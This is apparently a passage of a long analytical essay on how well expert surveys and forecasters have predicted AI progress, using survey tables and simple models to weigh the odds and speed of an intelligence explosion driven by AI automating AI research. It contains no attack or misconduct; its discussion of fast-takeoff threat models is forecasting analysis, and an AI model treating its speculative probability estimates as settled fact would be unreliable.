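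The superforecasters made a mistake similar to the AI Impacts panel's mistake about poker. In the tournament's opening stage, they were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. They had overlooked Minerva, a Google model that had just reached 50%. Steinhardt suggests that they may have run out of time. They later raised their forecasts. According to Hadshar, the teams' reasons for expecting slow progress included that scaling might stop working and that training data might run out.

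Across all 38 questions, including those about climate and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The typical individual didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, so they might not do as well on questions about AI alone.

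Metaculus has the best record in Steinhardt's contest, but its wider record on AI is mixed. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, in which its forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by a score of 1.25 across all topics and by 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. Its dates for general AI have also been unstable. After GPT-3, users moved one of them from 2055 to 2033, then added about 15 years for no obvious reason before the sharp drop in April 2022.

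More recent panels have also expected too little. Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is about 6% a year at a constant rate. AI did so in November 2026, about a year after the paper, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Events with a 6% chance do sometimes happen, so this alone doesn't show that the experts were wrong, but it is another miss in the same direction.

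In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best model at the time could manage tasks of an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The same experts expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, although that length is less than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result.

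The panelists did raise their expectations of AI over the previous nine months. At the start and end of that period, they rated the impact they expected from AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

AI systems may soon offer an alternative to all of these groups. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is unclear how well they do on less conventional questions. Comparing them with the survey panels would also require a long record of predicting AI milestones, which they don't have.

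### Forecasts that expected too much

In the 2022 tournament, both groups were too optimistic about clean energy, so a general tendency to underestimate technology doesn't explain the errors. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The 2016 AI panel was also too optimistic about folding laundry. These tasks all depend on building and running physical equipment, which improves more slowly than software.

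The leaders of AI companies have also been slightly too optimistic, according to Todd, who compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted for six months' time tended to take between six and 18 months. In the same comparison, the public and superforecasters had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less.

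Their most famous predictions look worse than that. By September 2026, the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger had given final verdicts on five predictions in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and it rated four as failures. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be among the most extreme, so its success rate is a poor measure of how accurate these people usually are.

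The remaining failure is Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025, though that grade depends heavily on how the grader treats a near miss. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic, Amodei's company, in September. For that company, the forecast was less than a year early, a smaller error than the 2022 panel made on most of the language milestones that have firm dates.

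## Drawing inferences about expert forecasts of takeoff

The panels' errors on language milestones are weak evidence about takeoff. They are a good reason to distrust any exact date for HLMI, but nobody can use them to calculate a better one, and they have little bearing on how fast AI would improve after HLMI. Errors on tasks close to AI research are more informative, and the 2023 panel's dates for those tasks already look much too late.

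### The odds of an intelligence explosion

The typical answers about an explosion have barely changed since 2016. Grace and colleagues report these medians, each based on between 213 and 386 replies:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that technological progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
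| Chance that AI is vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

The survey gave a factor of ten as an example of a dramatic speed-up. "Vastly better" could mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper.

Quoting only the two-year figures makes the panels look more sceptical than they were. The typical respondent thought HLMI would probably make progress something like ten times faster, but over decades.

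A forecaster can consistently give the explosion argument even odds and a speed-up within two years only 20%. Someone could accept the argument and still think the speed-up would take longer than two years, or that it would start before HLMI or well after it.

Experts also disagreed more than the medians show. In 2016, according to Grace and colleagues, the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25% for the probability of vastly better AI within two years, and from 5% to 50% for a dramatic speed-up. In that panel, 29% thought the explosion argument was likely or quite likely to be correct and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, so the median was right on the edge of "about even". AI Impacts reports almost the same split for 2023, with 29% answering on the likely side and 47% on the unlikely side.

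### HLMI, full automation and the job of AI researcher

The dates for HLMI and full automation of labor moved more than the explosion odds did. These are the aggregate dates in the 2025 paper by Grace and colleagues:

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
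| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The gap between the 50% dates for HLMI and full automation of labour was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. A less direct method supports the earlier date, the one for HLMI. The organisers asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how far it had moved towards human-level performance in that time. Extending those rates in a straight line gave a median of 19 years from 2023, or 2042. But this estimate is for individual areas, and HLMI requires human-level performance in all of them.

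The most important occupation on the list for takeoff is AI researcher, because an intelligence explosion depends on automating that job. AI Impacts points out that the 2016 median answer of 50 years for this job was later than the 40 years for HLMI, which is inconsistent if HLMI includes every task. The aggregate forecasts for the job were later still. Grace and colleagues give 80 years for respondents who had studied in Europe, 124 for North America and 109 for Asia, even though the Asian group expected HLMI in 30 years.

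The forecast date for automating the job of AI researcher was about 25 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey, according to AI Impacts. It was still later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues show the 2023 date only on a chart, where it falls between 2050 and 2116.

Respondents may have found it especially hard to imagine machines doing their own jobs. When Grace and colleagues asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences. These answers could also be sincere judgments of difficulty, because AI researchers do many things that are hard to specify, such as choosing which problem is worth a year's work. But they are hard to reconcile with the same panel's dates for research tasks, which were decades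 earlier.

### Three research tasks from the 2023 survey

The 2023 survey added several tasks that are part of an AI researcher's work. In each of the three below, the system gets a short description or a published study and no further help from people.

| Task | 2023 aggregate date | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Download an open language model and fine-tune it to do better on a chosen benchmark | By 2028 | Met by November 2025 |
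| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | 2035 | Probably feasible |
| Carry out a study and write a paper good enough for such a conference | 2042 | Probably feasible |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further for a particular purpose. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours and one powerful chip to improve small open models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025, raised one model's score on a test of using software tools to 89%, compared with 67% for the version tuned by that model's own developer. The agents usually did worse than the developers, but the milestone only requires an improvement.

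The evidence on replication is older. For *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 20 conference papers without the original code, and divided each paper into small requirements that a grader could check. The best agent met 21% of them. On three of the papers, people with machine-learning doctorates reached 41% after 48 hours of work. The milestone is easier in one respect, because it doesn't forbid using the original code. Agents now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a leading lab could probably build an agent that replicates most papers. A strict judge would still want replications that meet the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, which the milestone names.

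An AI-written paper passed peer review in 2025, but at a lower standard than the milestone requires. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues describe submitting three papers by their system to an ICLR workshop, where one scored well enough to be accepted. The team had picked the three from a larger number, and workshops accept a much higher share of papers than the main conference does.

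Systems have improved a great deal since then, including at deciding what to try. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments for eight open-ended research tasks while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Writing up a result is easier than designing the experiments, so the milestone is probably feasible. If so, the 2023 panel's date was about 16 years too late, an error as large as its errors on mathematics.

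### Scaling the HLMI date by the size of the error

A simple way to use the milestones would be to assume that the 2016 panel was wrong about HLMI by the same proportion. If a task took a fraction *r* of the time forecast, the correction multiplies the HLMI forecast of 45 years by *r*:

corrected wait = 45 × (actual wait ÷ forecast wait)

The results depend almost entirely on which task is chosen. The table counts from the end of May 2016, the middle of the survey period, and uses the aggregate forecasts.

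| Milestone | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Ratio | HLMI date after scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishable theorems | 43.4 | 10.4 | 0.24 | 2027 |
| Putnam competition | 33.8 | 9.5 | 0.28 | 2029 |
| History essay | 9.6 | 6.5 | 0.68 | 2047 |
| 5 km race | 11.8 | 9.9 | 0.84 | 2054 |
| Factoid questions | 7.2 | 9.3 | 1.29 | 2074 |
| Folding laundry | 5.6 | Over 10.5 | Over 1.87 | After 2100 |

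The theorem row uses the lenient reading, under which AI met that milestone in October 2026. Even among the language milestones, the dates for the essay and factoid milestones are 27 years apart.

None of these dates is a valid correction. If the essay's ratio measured a general bias in the panel, it would also correct the panel's other forecasts, but it doesn't. Applying it would have put the Putnam milestone in 2039, but AI reached it in 2025. The forecast for laundry-folding was already too early, and the ratio would have moved it to 2020.

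Treating the error as a proportion is also arbitrary. Machines reached the essay milestone about three years earlier than forecast, so one could equally subtract three years from the HLMI date. That would give 2058 instead of 2047, and a single milestone isn't enough to tell which rule is right.

A milestone can also arrive early even if the forecast was reasonable. A 50% date should be too late half of the time. The two illustrative curves that roughly reproduce the panel's essay forecast give about a 31% chance that the essay would be feasible within 6.5 years. An event with a 31% chance is not surprising enough to justify changing a 45-year forecast by 14 years. The mathematics results were much more surprising, but they concern only mathematics.

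The date of HLMI also depends on the slowest tasks. An AI that could prove any theorem but couldn't wire a house would not count as HLMI. This seems to be a reason to scale the HLMI forecast by the laundry ratio, but that ratio has no final value yet. Each additional year without a suitable robot adds eight years to the scaled HLMI date, and a successful demonstration next month would stop the increase. The scaled date therefore depends too heavily on when one robot can fold shirts.

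The choice of question matters as much as the choice of task. Applying the theorem ratio to the 122-year forecast for full automation of labor gives 2046, and applying the essay ratio gives 2099. The essay ratio applied to HLMI and the theorem ratio applied to full automation both give about 2047. The 2023 panel's HLMI date was also 2047, but that agreement is a coincidence and doesn't support the method.

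### Why a wrong date doesn't imply a wrong speed

A person could be badly wrong about the date of HLMI and still answer two of the survey's three explosion questions well, because those two concern the time between HLMI and vastly better AI. For example, if a panel expects HLMI in 2061 and vastly better AI in 2091, and both arrive 20 years early, the panel is still right about the 30 years between them.

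If the panel underestimated the pace of everything, including what comes after HLMI, its error about dates would also imply an error about speed. If everything happens in 0.68 of the time the panel imagined, two real years correspond to 2.9 of the panel's years. The panel's median probability of vastly better AI was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty, and a straight line between them gives about 12% at 2.9 years. Using the theorem ratio instead of 0.68 gives about 21%. The true curve may rise faster at first, which would make both figures somewhat higher, but vastly better AI within two years would probably remain less likely than not.

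The uneven order of progress matters more. Machines have reached the panel's mathematics milestones decades early but still can't fold laundry as fast as a shop employee. If that pattern continues, AI could take over AI research long before it can do every physical job. An intelligence explosion could then begin before HLMI, and the two-year period in the survey's questions would start too late. Technological progress might already be ten times faster by the time HLMI arrived, and a further dramatic increase within two years could then be unlikely. So a low answer to that question isn't necessarily a forecast of slow takeoff.

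The question about the explosion argument avoids this problem because it starts from AI doing nearly all research and development. It is the best of the three questions for judging what respondents thought of the feedback loop, and the typical respondent gave the argument an even chance of being right.

Another part of the survey is relevant to speed, although it doesn't mention takeoff. The organisers asked how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with only half as much of some input. AI Impacts gives a median answer for 2016 of 30% less progress with half the researcher effort. The median was 50% for a slower fall in the cost of computing. If the relationship between researcher effort *E* and the rate of progress *P* is a power law, the first answer implies

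P ∝ E^0.51, because 0.5^0.51 ≈ 0.7

On that formula, ten times the effort would make progress about 3.3 times as fast, and making it ten times as fast would take nearly 90 times the effort. A company could plausibly run enough AI researchers to equal 90 times its human staff, so the panel's answers are consistent with an explosion. They also suggest that computing power could limit one, since more researchers don't help if they have to wait for chips.

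This calculation extrapolates from answers about halving an input to a ninetyfold increase, so the exact figures are unreliable. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people misunderstood the 2023 version of the question, because surprisingly many said that halving an input would have made no difference or would have stopped all progress.

### Discounting low odds because experts underrate progress

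People who underestimated machines' progress in language and mathematics may probably have underestimated takeoff too, in which case the probability of takeoff within two years should be higher than their 10% or 20%. The strongest evidence for this comes from AI research. The 2023 panel thought that machines were 19 years from writing a publishable machine-learning paper and that the automation of AI researchers would come even later. If machines can already do much of this work, the panel probably gave too low a probability to the premise of the explosion argument.

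The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar inference in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

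Mathematics is a better guide to AI research than school essays are, because mathematics and AI research both require long chains of original reasoning. But a computer can check a proof quickly, so an AI system can practise on enormous numbers of problems and learn from its mistakes. Testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks on thousands of chips. Progress in AI research could therefore be slower than progress in mathematics, even if the same model did both.

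In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate that Patel published, Ege Erdil put about a 20% chance on an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. The 20% isn't comparable with the panels' figures because theirs assume that HLMI has already arrived. The 2040 date is roughly comparable with the 2023 panel's 2116 for full automation of labor. Erdil is on the slower side of the current debate, but still expects full automation about 76 years sooner than that panel did.

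Interviews suggest that opinions about an intelligence explosion depend partly on where people work. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies building the most advanced systems.

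Academics were probably overrepresented in the surveys. Grace and colleagues report that about 82% of the 2016 respondents worked in academia. When they compared samples of people who replied and people who didn't in 2023, industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who replied. A panel with more people from companies might have given higher odds of an explosion. Those people are worth listening to because they see unreleased systems, but their careers and shares depend on AI being important. The 25 interviewees were also hand-picked, so they can't represent the field.

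The main argument against discounting the low odds is that the panels' errors went in both directions. The 2016 panel expected robots and some games too early. The 2022 panel's errors on language probably came largely from not knowing what existing systems could do, and a question about the distant consequences of HLMI doesn't test that knowledge.

Alexander objects more generally to correcting weak forecasts in whichever direction a critic prefers. People who expect AI late can blame the experts for believing hype, and people who expect it soon can blame them for assuming things will stay the same. Many of the experts have already tried to allow for both biases, so a critic who adds a correction replaces hundreds of considered guesses with one hasty one.

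This objection works well against corrections based on a hunch about experts' psychology. It is weaker against a correction based on their forecasting record, which for mathematics and research tasks is now bad enough to justify one. The correction should apply to the date when AI can do most AI research. It supports higher odds of an explosion starting soon, but not necessarily higher odds that progress would speed up tenfold once it started.

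### Treating the errors as noise

A more cautious conclusion is that the forecasts are noisy, so we should be less certain in both directions. In 2023, Alexander concluded from the survey and other forecasts that AI able to do anything humans can do would most likely arrive in 10 to 40 years, with plenty of room for error on either side. The gap between the panels' dates for HLMI and full automation is good evidence of noise.

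Becoming less certain has a different effect on a probability than on a date. A wider range around 2047 can still have 2047 in the middle. But 10% is already close to zero, so admitting that it may be badly wrong tends to raise it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the panel's 10% is a good estimate and a 50% chance that it is worthless, and would otherwise guess 40%. The combined estimate is

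0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%

This result depends mostly on the fallback guess of 40%. Someone whose own guess was 2% would end up at 6%, below the panel's figure. So noise alone doesn't justify higher odds of an explosion, but it makes the answer depend more on other arguments, such as whether limited computing power would slow progress.

The explosion medians were the same before and after ChatGPT, even though the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. This stability doesn't show that the medians are reliable. Respondents may have had good reason to treat the two questions separately, since ChatGPT revealed little about what happens after HLMI. But 10% and 20% are also the kind of round numbers people give when they think something is unlikely and have no way to calculate its probability. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right.

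### Fluent language without an explosion

Sceptics can point out that machines learned to write, translate and converse without setting off an intelligence explosion. This counts against the view that a machine able to converse like a person would already be close to human level at everything else. Four years after ChatGPT came out, robots still can't do many ordinary jobs.

The arrival of programs that can write a history essay, without an explosion, is only weak evidence against the explosion argument itself. Nobody thought that such a program could do nearly all research and development, so believers and sceptics would both have expected it to arrive without an explosion.

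A better test is how much AI research machines now do and whether this has sped up the whole process. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings, which may be wrong about who was leading.

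A simple formula shows why 26% needn't cause a dramatic speed-up. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at the same pace as before, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

For *s* = 0.26, the speed-up is only 1.35. A tenfold speed-up requires *s* = 0.9. This is Amdahl's law, and it explains why the survey's argument assumes that AI does "nearly all" research and development. Until AI's share is close to that, the remaining human work limits the overall pace.

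The formula underestimates the speedup in some ways, because people can move to tasks AI can't yet do, and AI may find better methods no human would have tried. In other ways it overestimates the speedup, because AI doesn't work instantly and experiments take time on limited hardware. But it shows that the lack of an explosion in 2026 is what both sides should expect at the level of automation Anthropic reports.

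Code output is a poor proxy for research progress. Infobae reported in October 2026 that code contributed per engineer at Anthropic in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. If research progress rose in proportion to code, the company would already be far past the survey's example of a tenfold speed-up. More likely, writing code is no longer the main limit, and other stages of research now take most of the time.

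Sceptics would have much better evidence if AI came to lead 80% or 90% of research and progress stayed at about the same speed. If progress clearly accelerated as AI's share rose, that would support the feedback argument well before HLMI. We would learn far more from either result than from asking experts again about the two years after HLMI, which nobody has seen.

### Whether policymakers should use the forecasts at all

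Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this kind of number as a basis for policy. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) is about human extinction, but much of its argument also applies to takeoff. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. Takeoff forecasters have to rely on personal judgment because they have no records of earlier intelligence explosions and no accepted theory of how one would unfold. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on judgments that nobody can check.

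They also doubt that a good record on other questions would help. A forecaster can show skill on elections by making hundreds of forecasts and comparing them with the results. Forecasts of an event that happens at most once can't be tested this way, and someone who does well on ordinary questions may have no special ability to judge it. For the same reason, even a perfect record on language milestones such as essays and translation wouldn't have proved that the panel was right about intelligence explosions.

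The survey results support much of this case. Grace and colleagues warn against treating experts' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth, and note that their respondents were experts in AI rather than forecasting. A law that took effect only if the median answer rose from 10% to 15% would be absurd.

But governments have to assume something about takeoff. A government that prepares for nothing is acting as if a fast takeoff were very unlikely or preparation were useless, and it has no better records or theory to justify that. Alexander similarly says that in ordinary conversation, people who hear that nobody knows when AI will reach human level often take this as permission to believe whichever date they already preferred.

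Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that make sense under a wide range of estimates. A good example is requiring leading labs to report how much of their research is done by AI. A government that expects a slow takeoff would learn how AI affects productivity, and one that fears a fast takeoff would get some warning. Policies that would be very expensive if that fear is mistaken, such as a long halt to AI development, are harder to justify this way because the case for them depends much more on how likely a fast takeoff is.
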